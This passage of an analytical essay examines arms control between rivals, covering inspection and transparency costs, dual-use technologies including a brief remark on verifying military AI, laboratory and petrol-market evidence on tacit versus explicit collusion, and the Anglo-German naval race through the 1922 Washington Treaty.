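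This implies that tacit restraint can delay a treaty. Rivals who already restrain themselves lose less by going without one, so each can hold out longer. In Fearon's main example, the average delay was one year when each side's yearly loss from having no agreement was five times the yearly difference between the two deals. If tacit restraint removes four-fifths of that loss, the same formula gives an average delay of five years.

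Talks can also reopen a question that tacit restraint had settled. Rivals may have accepted an obvious line because they had no way to propose another, and negotiations give them one. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that governments have sought disarmament, stability and military advantage from arms control, often all at once, and shows how the Nixon administration combined these aims in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A government seeking an advantage has little reason to accept a line merely because it is obvious. Fearon allows, however, that a focal point might speed up agreement. A treaty that writes down an existing limit should therefore be easier to reach than one that sets a new ratio of forces.

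### When no level of inspection is both sufficient and safe

Rivals could overcome secrecy by letting inspectors in, but Coe and Vaynman explain that they often refuse because inspectors learn more than whether a state complies. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns its layout, what else is there and how well it is defended. The security a state loses this way is the transparency cost.

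In their model, one state might arm and the other monitors it. Inspection has to be intrusive enough to deter the first state from cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the second would do better to use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces. An open deal is possible only if some level of inspection meets both requirements.

The payoffs used earlier give a simplified illustration. At a discount factor of 0.6, permanent restraint is worth 7.5, and the detection rate has to be at least 67 per cent. Suppose satellites alone provide 30 per cent, and an attack based on what they show would be worth 4 to the monitoring state. If every ten percentage points of detection added by inspectors make an attack worth 1 more, that state will prefer to attack once detection passes 65 per cent, so no level of inspection is both sufficient and safe. If inspectors reveal less, so that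 each ten points add only 0.6 to the value of an attack, any detection rate from 67 to 88 per cent will work.

Coe and Vaynman find that without a transparency cost, some deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. This differs from the earlier finding that a decisive breakout can make restraint impossible, partly because the states in their model also bargain over other disputes. The monitoring state can therefore reward restraint with concessions and withdraw them if it detects cheating. Rivals who do not negotiate would find such a bargain hard to arrange. The result also depends on the assumption that cheating is unlikely to succeed before the other side can react. If a state could complete a breakout between inspections, even perfect inspectors might report it too late.

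In their model, the simplest limit to agree on may require the most intrusive inspection. A complete ban on nuclear weapons, for example, needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden weapons matter far more if the rival has none.

### Iraq and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman apply the argument to Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Her total includes terms that victors imposed on defeated enemies, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so rivals of similar strength have made fewer. The count doesn't show how many other deals were possible,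 or how often fear of inspection prevented them.

The United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but American intelligence could not provide it. Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, almost always at sites connected with Saddam's own safety. He lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials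 discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between proof and safety, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. The recordings are good evidence of why Iraq resisted inspection, but the claim about the war is weaker because it assumes Washington would have left Saddam in power once it was sure he had disarmed.

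Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily observe, but did not limit armies or air forces. Britain opposed inspection partly because it would have shown France how weak Britain's defences were.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers at existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept Soviet inspectors either. SALT I succeeded eight years later without inspections, which Coe and Vaynman credit to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, a study of technologies with both civilian and military uses, argue instead that Soviet missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s both used the same boosters and launch sites, but by the early 1970s the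 missiles were in underground silos and American analysts could tell them apart. A freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, so it had reason to refuse whatever the terms of inspection.

The INF talks are a better test because the rivals and the weapons were the same in both rounds. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not keep track of them. In the first round, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but later realised that it could not accept these itself. In the second, it proposed access to only one missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about inspection, having decided that their generals were resisting it mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The harm a government expects from inspection therefore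 depends partly on whose secrets it thinks it is protecting.

### Technologies with civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe identify two features of a technology that make this problem better or worse. One is how easily an observer can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones. When the two are hard to tell apart, a rival can disguise military work as civilian, so monitoring has to be more intrusive. The other is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. An inspector who examines a widely used technology is more likely to learn about other weapons and commercial secrets.

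They classified 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time, making 29 cases in all.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements that rely on intelligence or restrict inspectors' access |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material, chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspection or a narrow scope | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

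Governments can accept inspection more easily when a technology is not closely integrated with the rest of their military, as was the case with nuclear technology. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required inspection. Governments could tolerate it because a visit to a reactor reveals little about tanks, aircraft or army bases. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal commercial nuclear secrets, but they did not mention any wider military danger. They also saw a benefit, since inspection could assure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

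Satellites became harder to regulate as they became more useful. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that the disclosures needed for closer monitoring could create an unacceptable risk.

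Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right cell of the table a "dead zone" for arms control. It contains only five cases, and one of them, biotechnology, did lead to a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, though it has serious verification problems. Sixteen of the 29 cases are in the cell above it. Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies themselves, and they found that in some cases, such as hypersonic vehicles, states had other reasons to avoid an agreement. The pattern helps anticipate which problems negotiators will face, but it is weak evidence that a particular agreement is impossible.

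They expected military AI to fall into the dead zone, because telling it apart from civilian AI could require access to the inner workings of systems that both armies and companies use widely. They suggested that governments might do better to restrict how states use such a technology than to restrict who has it. Harmful use is easier to observe, but a victim can respond only after the damage is done.

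### Finding a violation in time

Inspectors only need to find serious violations early enough for the other side to respond. In 1932 the British Admiralty accepted that spies would miss small breaches of the limits on warship tonnage, because they would readily notice large ones.

A state can make up for weak inspection by preparing a faster response. Suppose a rival needs twelve months to turn a secret violation into a decisive advantage, and the state needs eight months to respond. Inspectors then have four months to find the violation. If they visit monthly and each visit has an independent 40 per cent chance of finding it, they have an 87 per cent chance of finding it in time. If the state needs eleven months to respond, inspectors have time for only one visit, and the chance falls to 40 per cent.

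Response time includes the time a government takes to decide what to do. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, complains that the US government is typically "loath to call out and seriously act upon opponents' non-compliance" because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The history of SALT II partly supports this. Reagan reported Soviet violations to Congress in 1984, but in June 1985 he repeated that the United States would not undercut the treaty, though he may simply have judged that the remaining limits were worth keeping. Governments can also have a practical reason to stay silent, because publishing evidence of cheating may make future cheating harder to detect.

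### Whether treaties change what states do

States may comply with a treaty only because it requires restraint they would have shown anyway. Fearon argues that governments have little reason to negotiate seriously over a deal they do not expect to enforce, so the treaties they sign will tend to be ones they can keep. He cites the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who argue that states cooperate only as deeply as they think they can enforce. A good record of compliance may then show that governments chose promises that were easy to keep. Verdier reports that states generally comply more with binding agreements but that non-binding ones may be more ambitious, so comparing treaties with informal agreements does not solve the problem.

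Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the international order while its opponents want to upset it. On this view, rivals will agree to limit only weapons they can do without.

One reply is that a government may be willing to hold back only if it is confident that its rival will too. A treaty that provides that confidence changes what both sides do, even though both wanted restraint from the start.

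Governments may also turn to treaties when they are less sure of cooperation. Vaynman argues that states which expect each other to cooperate can manage informally, without monitoring. If political upheaval makes one of them less predictable, they have reason to put their arrangement in writing and exchange some information, which she calls hedging. Rivals who expect each other to cheat normally sign nothing, but if upheaval gives them some hope of cooperation, they may take a chance on a treaty with intrusive monitoring, which she calls risking. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and Vaynman thinks such doubts probably helped make the INF Treaty possible. If she is right, comparing compliance rates between treaties and informal agreements could make treaties look less effective than they are, because informal agreements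 would cover the easier cases.

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, whom Fearon quotes, reply that governments would not put so much effort into drafting and monitoring treaties unless they expected treaties to constrain conduct. That effort suggests governments believe treaties work, but they could be mistaken or value the negotiations for other reasons.

Fearon suggests studying a whole area of policy over time, including periods without serious talks, rather than only the treaties states signed. Cases where a government gave up weapons it had already built or planned are also useful. The INF Treaty is one such case, since it required both governments to eliminate missiles they already had. But a year later Gorbachev announced large troop cuts without asking for anything in return, so he might have given up some of the missiles without a treaty.

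## Evidence from price-setting firms and laboratory games

It is hard to tell from treaties whether talking helps rivals hold back, because governments tend to sign agreements they already expect to keep. Firms that sell the same product offer a cleaner test. Two petrol companies earn more if both charge high prices, but each can win customers by undercutting the other, so they face much the same temptation as two states in an arms race. For a firm, holding back means keeping its price up or its output down. Economists call this collusion, whether or not the firms have spoken to each other. Collusion harms customers, whereas restraint between armed rivals may benefit everyone.

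Competition law treats explicit and implicit collusion differently. The Sherman Act prohibits price fixing in the United States, and Article 101 of the Treaty of Rome prohibits it in the European Union. *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014) describes these laws as effectively banning conversations in which firms make threats and promises about prices. A firm that watches its rivals and matches their high prices without any such conversation generally breaks no law. This distinction also matters to AI companies considering a joint pause. The boundary is unclear, however, because a firm can use its prices to send a message.

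Economic theory gives less weight to the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, point out that firms cannot enforce an illegal agreement in court, so talking leaves their incentives to cheat unchanged. In many models, firms can sustain the same prices whether or not they talk. Yet firms keep risking large fines to talk. Researchers cannot learn why from court records, which cover only firms that chose to form a cartel and were caught. In a laboratory, researchers can decide who may talk and can read every message.

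### The number of rivals

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, ran markets of two, three, four and five firms under the same rules. Each player chose how much to produce, and the price fell for everyone as total output rose. Pairs limited their output to some extent. Groups of three produced about as much as theory predicts when each firm maximizes its own profit in a single round. Groups of four and five never colluded, and typically produced at least that much.

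More practice does not seem to help larger groups coordinate. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth had players repeat a game of this kind for 1,200 periods. Pairs slowly learned to restrict output, but no group of four did so permanently. These results are more encouraging for a contest between two superpowers than for one among several countries or companies.

### What talking adds

Fonseca and Normann tested whether talking could overcome this difficulty. They put 168 students into markets of two, four, six or eight firms. In each period, every firm named a price from 0 to 100. The cheapest firm served all the customers, and tied firms shared them equally. Most groups played 29 periods in silence, then another 24 with a minute of typed chat before each one.

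A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period, and earns nothing afterwards if they retaliate permanently. With n firms, restraint requires a discount factor of at least (n − 1)/n. This is the earlier condition for a response after one period, with T = nR and P = 0. From the twenty-first period on, each game had a 5/6 chance of continuing to the next period, which acts as a discount factor of about 0.83.

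| Firms | Discount factor needed | Average price without talk | Average price with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Groups of four had enough reason to keep prices high, but they almost always failed to do so without talking. They probably had trouble settling on a price and trusting one another to charge it, which are problems that talking can solve. Groups of eight should have failed even when they could talk, yet their average price rose from about 1 to 55. Prices rose in all 24 markets once the players could talk.

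Talking raised prices most in groups of four. Pairs had less to gain because they already did fairly well without talking, while larger groups found their agreements harder to keep. The exact pattern is uncertain because each group size had only six markets. In *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) infer that firms that can coordinate tacitly may not bother to form a cartel. By the same reasoning, rivals should be most eager to negotiate when there are too many of them for tacit restraint but few enough to keep an agreement.

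The players' choice of price fits the idea of a focal point. When all the firms in a group that could talk charged the same price, that price was 100 on all but six occasions. Because 100 was also the most profitable price, the result does not show that players would have chosen an obvious price over a more profitable one. Once a group's prices fell below 100, they seldom returned to it, even though the members could still talk.

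Restraint also persisted after communication ended. In six more markets of four firms, Fonseca and Normann reversed the order, so that players could chat in the first phase but not in the second. The average price was 89 while they could talk and 67 afterwards, compared with 6 for groups of four that had not yet talked. Practice does not explain the difference, because groups that did not talk in either phase averaged about 6 in the second. Prices drifted down after the talking stopped, and the six markets varied widely, but the results suggest that negotiations can still help rivals after they end.

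### Which messages matter

Cooper and Kühn studied what the players need to say. Their 346 students played up to twenty rounds of two periods each, with a new opponent every round. In the first period, players earned 60 each if both chose a high price. If one undercut the other's high price with a medium price, the one who undercut earned 114 and the other lost 24. In the second period, players earned 120 each if both chose high, 90 if both chose medium and 30 if both chose low.

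Players could punish cheating in the second period, but only the harshest punishment made cheating less profitable than cooperating. A player who cooperated throughout earned 60 + 120 = 180. A player who cheated and then faced a low price earned at most 114 + 30 = 144. If the pair settled on medium prices instead, the cheater earned 114 + 90 = 204.

Nobody could communicate during the first ten rounds, and by the tenth 86 per cent of players were choosing the low price in the first period. Cooper and Kühn then gave different groups different ways to communicate:

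- **Proposals only.** Players could suggest prices for the first period. Cooperation rose briefly and then collapsed.
- **Proposals and consequences.** Players could also choose from a menu what should happen in the second period if the first went wrong. Cooperation again collapsed, and only 12 per cent chose the high price in the last round.
- **Free chat beforehand.** Cooperation fell for several rounds and then recovered, with 72 per cent choosing the high price in the last round.
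- **Free chat before both periods.** Cooperation stayed high throughout.

Players could use the menu to threaten the low price, but they tended to choose punishments too mild to deter cheating. When players could talk freely beforehand, some explicitly threatened the low price. Receiving this threat made a player about 26 percentage points less likely to cheat, whereas a promise of good behaviour had no reliable effect. Andres likewise found that communication raised prices only when it was very explicit about how the cartel would behave. Both results are consistent with Bunn and Holloway's judgement that governments got the best response when they stated their conditions in advance.

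The success of the last group contradicts a standard prediction. If a cheat and a victim can talk before the second period, both gain by agreeing to forget the offence, so the original threat should no longer deter cheating. Victims were indeed more forgiving. After their opponent cheated, 65 per cent of them still chose the high price, compared with 45 per cent in the group that could chat only beforehand. But they also used the chat to tell the cheats off, and nearly half of these conversations included an apology. Cooper and Kühn suggest that the reproaches punished cheats at little loss to the victims. A forum for complaints, such as the commission created under SALT I, might help governments in a similar way, though governments may be harder to embarrass than the students in the experiment.

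### Noisy information and accidental moves

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, tested how far cooperation depends on good information. They had 240 students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a 90 per cent chance of another period after each one. In most versions, players could not see each other's moves. Instead, both saw the same number, which tended to be higher when the other player had cooperated but included a random error. The table shows the results on a scale where 0 is the payoff from never cooperating and 1 is the payoff from always cooperating.

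| Error in the signal | Most that theory allows | What players achieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Low | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Medium | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| High | 0.00 | 0.47 |

When the signal had a high level of error, players scored about the same as a control group that changed opponents after every period (0.42). With such poor information, the prospect of meeting again made no detectable difference. As players gained experience, they learned to cooperate more when the signal was accurate and less when it was noisy. Aoyagi and Fréchette chose payoffs that encourage cooperation, so the order of the results is more informative than their size.

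*Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, by Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, reports an experiment that varied how long players had to wait before they could change their output. Reacting quickly normally helps collusion because a cheat has less time to profit, but this advantage disappeared when the price was a noisy guide to what the other player had done. A player who can respond at once may punish after seeing too few signals. Shortening the detection lag, which appeared purely beneficial in the earlier calculations, may therefore do little good if it means acting on worse evidence.

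Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied accidental moves rather than bad information. Their 384 subjects played a game in which, in most versions, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players saw each other's actual moves but could not tell whether they were deliberate, much as a government may not know whether a rival's leaders ordered a violation.

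Players adapted to errors by becoming slower to retaliate. Where the payoffs made cooperation sustainable, they kept cooperating 63 to 77 per cent of the time immediately after their partner's first defection, against 13 to 42 per cent in comparable games without errors. Few used tit-for-tat. The most common cooperative strategies included retaliating only after two defections in a row and giving up on cooperation only after two or three. Cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones in these games, although a substantial number of players defected every time. Players could evidently tolerate some errors, but not too many. With the most favourable payoffs, they cooperated in 78 per cent of moves when there were no errors, 82 per cent when the computer reversed one move in sixteen, and 59 per cent when it reversed one in eight. Camerer and colleagues repeated the study in 2016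 and confirmed its result, according to the entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's public record of replications.

The two players in these games had the same information. Acemoglu and Wolitzky expect more conflict when each side has private misperceptions. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) found that players could sustain some cooperation even when misperceptions were private, and that they were more lenient under noise than when they saw every move.

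### Petrol prices in Perth

Rivals outside a laboratory have to find a limit themselves. Since January 2001, a government scheme in Perth, Western Australia, has required petrol stations to submit the next day's prices by 2 p.m. and hold them for 24 hours. The government publishes every price, so the companies can monitor one another perfectly. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) analyses 1.6 million prices from 687 stations.

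Petrol prices in Perth rose in sudden jumps and then fell as stations undercut each other. For eight years the jumps came on different days of the week, and the average gap between them ranged from one week to five. Seeing how rivals responded had not been enough to produce a stable pattern. Between 2009 and 2012, the companies settled on two rules, raising prices every Thursday and cutting them by two cents a litre on each of the following days.

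BP, the largest retailer, led the change by raising prices at some of its stations on Wednesday, and its rivals followed on Thursday. Leading was expensive when the others did not cooperate. In August 2009 Caltex switched to Friday and the other companies followed, which left BP's stations charging 10 to 15 per cent more than their rivals for two days a week. BP kept raising prices on Wednesday for four months before giving in, and the pattern then broke down. In March 2010, BP skipped its usual Wednesday rise for one week and raised prices on Thursday instead. The other large companies did the same a week later.

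BP then went back to leading on Wednesdays, usually with only a small part of its network, and occasionally skipped the lead as a test. The first time it did so, two supermarket chains did not raise their prices on Thursday. In later trials both chains raised them, and in August 2012 BP stopped leading altogether. The Thursday rises and two-cent cuts continued, but the companies no longer matched each other's Thursday prices as exactly. This is roughly what Schelling's argument about simple limits would predict, since a day of the week is easier to agree on without talking than a price, which is a matter of degree.

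The average margin over the wholesale price doubled after March 2010, from about 5 to 10 cents a litre. Margins were also rising elsewhere in Australia, and Byrne and de Roos attribute between 1 and 3.5 cents of the increase to changes particular to Perth. They infer that companies may prefer simple rules even when they have full information, because simple rules are easy to try out and make departures easy to spot. They cannot rule out that the companies also spoke in private. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports that Australian petrol cartels in the 1990s needed 40 to 45 phone calls to coordinate, and that retailers in Melbourne later achieved similar results through shared price data alone.

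Firms can show more restraint when they see less of what their rivals do. After the settlement of another petrol case, one company lost access to detailed data on its rivals' prices, and competition became weaker. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, explain that losing the data in effect committed the company to its own prices. A company that cannot see a rival's small price cut cannot respond to it, which may prevent some price wars.

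### The Sugar Institute

In Perth, the government made companies' prices visible, but other rivals have had to arrange this themselves. Byrne and de Roos compare BP's simple rules with those of the Sugar Institute, a cartel of American sugar refiners. *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) describes how the refiners met to standardise their terms of business so that cheating would show. A seller can hide a price cut in a special discount, easy credit or free delivery. Rivals cannot tell such a cut from an ordinary difference in practice when every firm sells on its own terms, but they will suspect any exception to shared terms.

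Explicit talks can thus create the simplicity and visibility that tacit restraint needs. Each firm can then go back to watching the others and responding to what it sees. Governments that cannot agree on how many weapons each may have could still gain from agreeing on what counts as a weapon, how to display it, or which activities to announce in advance.

### From markets to weapons

The silent groups of four failed to coordinate because they had no reliable way to reach an agreement, even though they had good reason to keep one. States in a prisoner's dilemma have the same problem. They also have to act on ambiguous evidence and decide whether an apparent violation was an accident. These difficulties do not depend on what the players are competing for, so the experiments are useful evidence about them. However, the researchers chose the payoffs and told the players what they were, whereas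 a government has to guess its rival's payoffs.

Mistakes in the laboratory also cost very little. In the game with accidental moves, a player who cooperated while the other player cheated lost two points, worth about seven US cents. It is easy to be patient after a first offence when so little is at stake, but a government that feared for its survival might retaliate much sooner. Players also had dozens of periods in which to learn. Even petrol companies may need years. *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) describes retailers who went through three turbulent years and several price wars before they settled into a stable pattern. Nuclear powers could not safely learn by this kind of trial and error.

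The experimenters also supplied the information, so transparency had no downside for the players. Each laboratory firm was a single person who did not have to persuade generals or a legislature.

The largest difference is that nobody in these games could win outright. A firm that undercut seven others took every customer for that period, but all eight began the next one on equal terms. BP overcharged for four months and remained the market leader. Because the experiments leave out the possibility of a decisive win, they are a better guide to contests in which each side adds a few ships or missiles a year than to a race that one side might finish first.

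## Battleships, 1906 to 1936

Britain and Germany raced to build battleships for most of the decade before 1914, and the great powers limited them only in 1922, by treaty. Yet restraint without an agreement should have had a good chance, because the detection lag was short and the response window long. Battleships took years to finish and only a few well-known yards could build them, so they were hard to build in secret, and a rival that saw a new hull had time to start its own.

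Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in February 1906. The yearbook *Jane's Fighting Ships* rated it as the equal of two or three ordinary battleships, so Britain's long lead in older ships now counted for less. According to *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015), Germany's naval secretary, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, planned a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. He hoped it would have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea and would press Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power. His navy bill of 1906 provided for three capital ships (battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battle cruisers) a year, and the bill of 1908 raised the rate to four a year for the next four years.

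### The scare of 1909

Britain's budget for 1908–09 paid for only two new capital ships. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, this gave Britain twelve built or under construction to Germany's ten, a far narrower lead than even Tirpitz's plan required. Both governments could see these numbers, but the British could not tell how fast Germany would finish its ships. Guns, turrets and armour took a long time to make, and factories made them indoors. Britain itself had built *Dreadnought* in little more than a year, partly by stockpiling material and using guns ordered for other ships. Early in 1909 British politicians and newspapers suspected Germany of secretly speeding up its own programme.

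Parliament approved eight capital ships for 1909–10, four times as many as the year before. The German surge never came. The naval historian John H. Maurer (2014) counts 17 German capital ships launched between 1908 and 1912, about as many as the published navy laws provided for, and 29 British ones. The scare was a false alarm of the kind that makes restraint harder, although the published German programme was large enough that Britain might have built many of the extra ships anyway. German leaders also feared that the Royal Navy would attack before their fleet was ready.

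### Churchill's building holiday

In February 1912 the British war secretary, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to look for a settlement. The Germans wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a future European war, and the British wanted Germany to build substantially fewer ships. Neither side got what it wanted, and the German government went ahead with another navy bill. Bönker thinks the talks had no chance of succeeding, because Tirpitz could veto any deal and Britain mainly wanted to keep its superiority at a lower price.

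Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, tried a different method on 18 March 1912. He told Parliament that Britain would keep a 60 per cent lead in modern capital ships and would build two more for every one Germany added to its programme. He also offered a "holiday": if Germany dropped the three ships it planned for 1913, Britain would drop its own five, "without diplomatic negotiation, without any bargaining". This was an offer of conditional reciprocity, the approach Bunn and Holloway later found most effective in the Cold War.

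To see how the two promises worked, suppose Germany had 25 ships and Britain 40, a British lead of 60 per cent. If both took the holiday, Germany would stay at 62.5 per cent of British strength. If both built as planned, Germany would have 28 ships to Britain's 45, or 62.2 per cent. Germany could therefore save the money without losing relative strength. If Germany added one ship to its programme and Britain added two, Germany's relative strength would fall slightly. Churchill repeated the offer twice in 1913, and estimated in October that skipping a year would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million.

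Germany rejected Churchill's proposed pause in shipbuilding each time. Kaiser Wilhelm II replied that such an arrangement was possible only between allies, and the German ambassador said his government wanted better political relations before discussing ships. Tirpitz feared that the offer would encourage opponents of naval spending in the Reichstag, Germany's parliament, and a pause could also have put shipyard workers out of work. But the main obstacle was that a pause would have frozen the ratio between the two fleets, which Germany's naval leaders hoped to improve, and better information about each other's ships would not have settled that dispute.

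Bönker dismisses the talk of naval holidays as propaganda. Maurer takes it more seriously and cites a German ambassador who reported that Churchill meant it. Churchill also had domestic reasons to propose a holiday, since many in his Liberal Party hated naval spending and a German refusal would help him defend it. He privately admitted in 1914 that he did not expect agreement. German leaders could easily distrust a public offer from a minister with so much to gain from its rejection, and the British ambassador in Berlin reported that they could not stop believing Churchill had "something up his sleeve".

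The British could misread German conduct just as easily. In March 1913, days after Churchill renewed the offer in a speech, an opposition MP suggested that Germany's plan to spend an extra £4 million on military aircraft might be its reply. Churchill asked whether the MP really supposed that Germany had drawn up the plan since the speech (Hansard 1913).

Churchill made a last attempt in the spring of 1914, when he hoped to meet Tirpitz at the Kiel regatta. He wanted to discuss the naval holiday, limits on the size of ships, and mutual inspections, which he thought would reduce spying and the suspicion it caused. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, stopped the visit and suggested that naval attachés begin talks instead.

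### Sixteen to ten

On 6 February 1913 Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee that he had no objection to a ratio of sixteen British battleships to ten German. The authorised summary, which The Spectator printed, limited his acceptance to "the next few years". In March The Spectator reported that Churchill had described what amounts to tacit coordination. In his view, Britain and Germany now largely agreed on the relative size of their fleets for the next few years, through "an independent coincidence of opinion" rather than a bargain.

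Historians disagree about whether Britain and Germany were coordinating. Maurer (1992), in *The Anglo-German Naval Rivalry and Informal Arms Control, 1912-1914*, argues that leaders in both countries had concluded that they gained from holding back together, and that Churchill's policy worked as a modified form of tit-for-tat. Bönker argues that Germany had simply lost the race. Britain had raised new taxes in 1909 and could pay for whatever lead it wanted, while Germany struggled to find revenue and faced a growing number of domestic critics who wanted to put the army first.

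The numbers fit Bönker's account better. Tirpitz had originally aimed for two-thirds of British strength, or ten ships to fifteen, so accepting ten to sixteen was a very small concession. Germany then failed to build even that many. When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 modern capital ships in service or under construction and Germany had 26. The ratio would have allowed Germany 28, so it was not what limited German building.

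Britain's policy still had some effect. By early 1914 Tirpitz thought that more battleships would only help Churchill keep Britain ahead, although the Kaiser still wanted them. A shortage of money and the threat of a British response probably combined to limit German building, because the threat made each extra ship a waste of scarce funds. There is little sign that Germany held back in exchange for British restraint, and it had refused the naval holiday that would have preserved the ratio Tirpitz accepted.

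The ratio also left several questions open. Commentators disagreed about whether it included the ships that the British Dominions were providing. Without those ships, Britain's lead might be only 50 per cent by 1916. It was also unclear what would happen if the Mediterranean powers built more. Hansard's *Great Britain and Germany* records that when two MPs asked whether the ratio might allow competitive building to stop, the government told them to wait for the next naval budget.

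The ratio did not cover readiness, and the rivals continued to compete on it. In 1913 Churchill told MPs that naval spending had risen because the navy was keeping more ships in full or active commission, not because of the number of new ships (Hansard, *Mr Churchill's Statement*). In the spring of 1914 Tirpitz asked for another 150 to 200 million marks, largely to make the German fleet readier to attack, and the chancellor refused for diplomatic and financial reasons.

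### The Anglo-French race

Half a century earlier, Britain had raced against France without any arms negotiations. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) compares that race with the Soviet-American nuclear competition, in which the two sides negotiated for decades, to examine why only some rivals turn to diplomacy.

France had traditionally accepted a navy two-thirds the strength of Britain's, but sought equality after the two countries quarrelled over Syria in 1840. It turned to steam power and later to ironclads, wooden ships covered in armour plate, hoping to make Britain's larger fleet obsolete. Britain copied each step and built more. The British public panicked about a French invasion three times between 1847 and 1861, although the radical politician Richard Cobden thought a warship being built in a French yard was as hard to hide as a large hotel being built in Paris. France invited Britain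 to monitor its dockyards in 1853 and 1861, but Britain declined both times. By 1866 Britain again had three ships for every two of France's.

*To Arms Control or Not* tests three possible explanations for the difference between the two races:

- **A common standard for comparing forces.** Neither pair of rivals had one, because new technology kept changing what each ship or missile was worth. This factor was much the same in both races, so it cannot explain why only one led to negotiations.
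- **Intelligence about the rival.** British knowledge of French ships was good throughout, while American knowledge of Soviet forces was poor at first and improved later. But good intelligence had no consistent effect. It made it possible to verify superpower treaties, and it also allowed Britain and France to compete fairly safely without one.
- **The link between the arms race and wider political relations.** Britain and France fought as allies in the Crimean War and negotiated a trade agreement while they were building against each other. The naval race was largely separate from their diplomacy. American and Soviet leaders saw their arms race as part of a hostile relationship that could end in nuclear war, and they had more reason to negotiate.

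Only the last explanation held up. It rests on two cases chosen because they were extreme opposites, and the article does not present them as typical. Three invasion panics also make it debatable how separate the Anglo-French race was from politics. The Anglo-German race, a further case, was closely tied to the two countries' political rivalry. They tried repeatedly to negotiate, as the article would predict, but failed every time. A link to politics may therefore better explain why rivals start negotiating than whether they agree.

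The comparison also shows that observable feedback does not always lead to restraint. Britain could see French ships clearly and responded by building more of its own. Seeing them limited Britain's fears and helped it judge how much to build, but visibility did not give either navy a reason to stop.

### The Washington Treaty

Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy negotiated a limit on capital ships in Washington between November 1921 and February 1922. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), set a total tonnage for each navy, with the British, American and Japanese totals in the ratio 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun with a bore over 16 inches.

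| | Capital-ship limit (tons) | Ships of the maximum size this allowed | Capital ships kept at first | Aircraft-carrier limit (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 18 | 135,000 |
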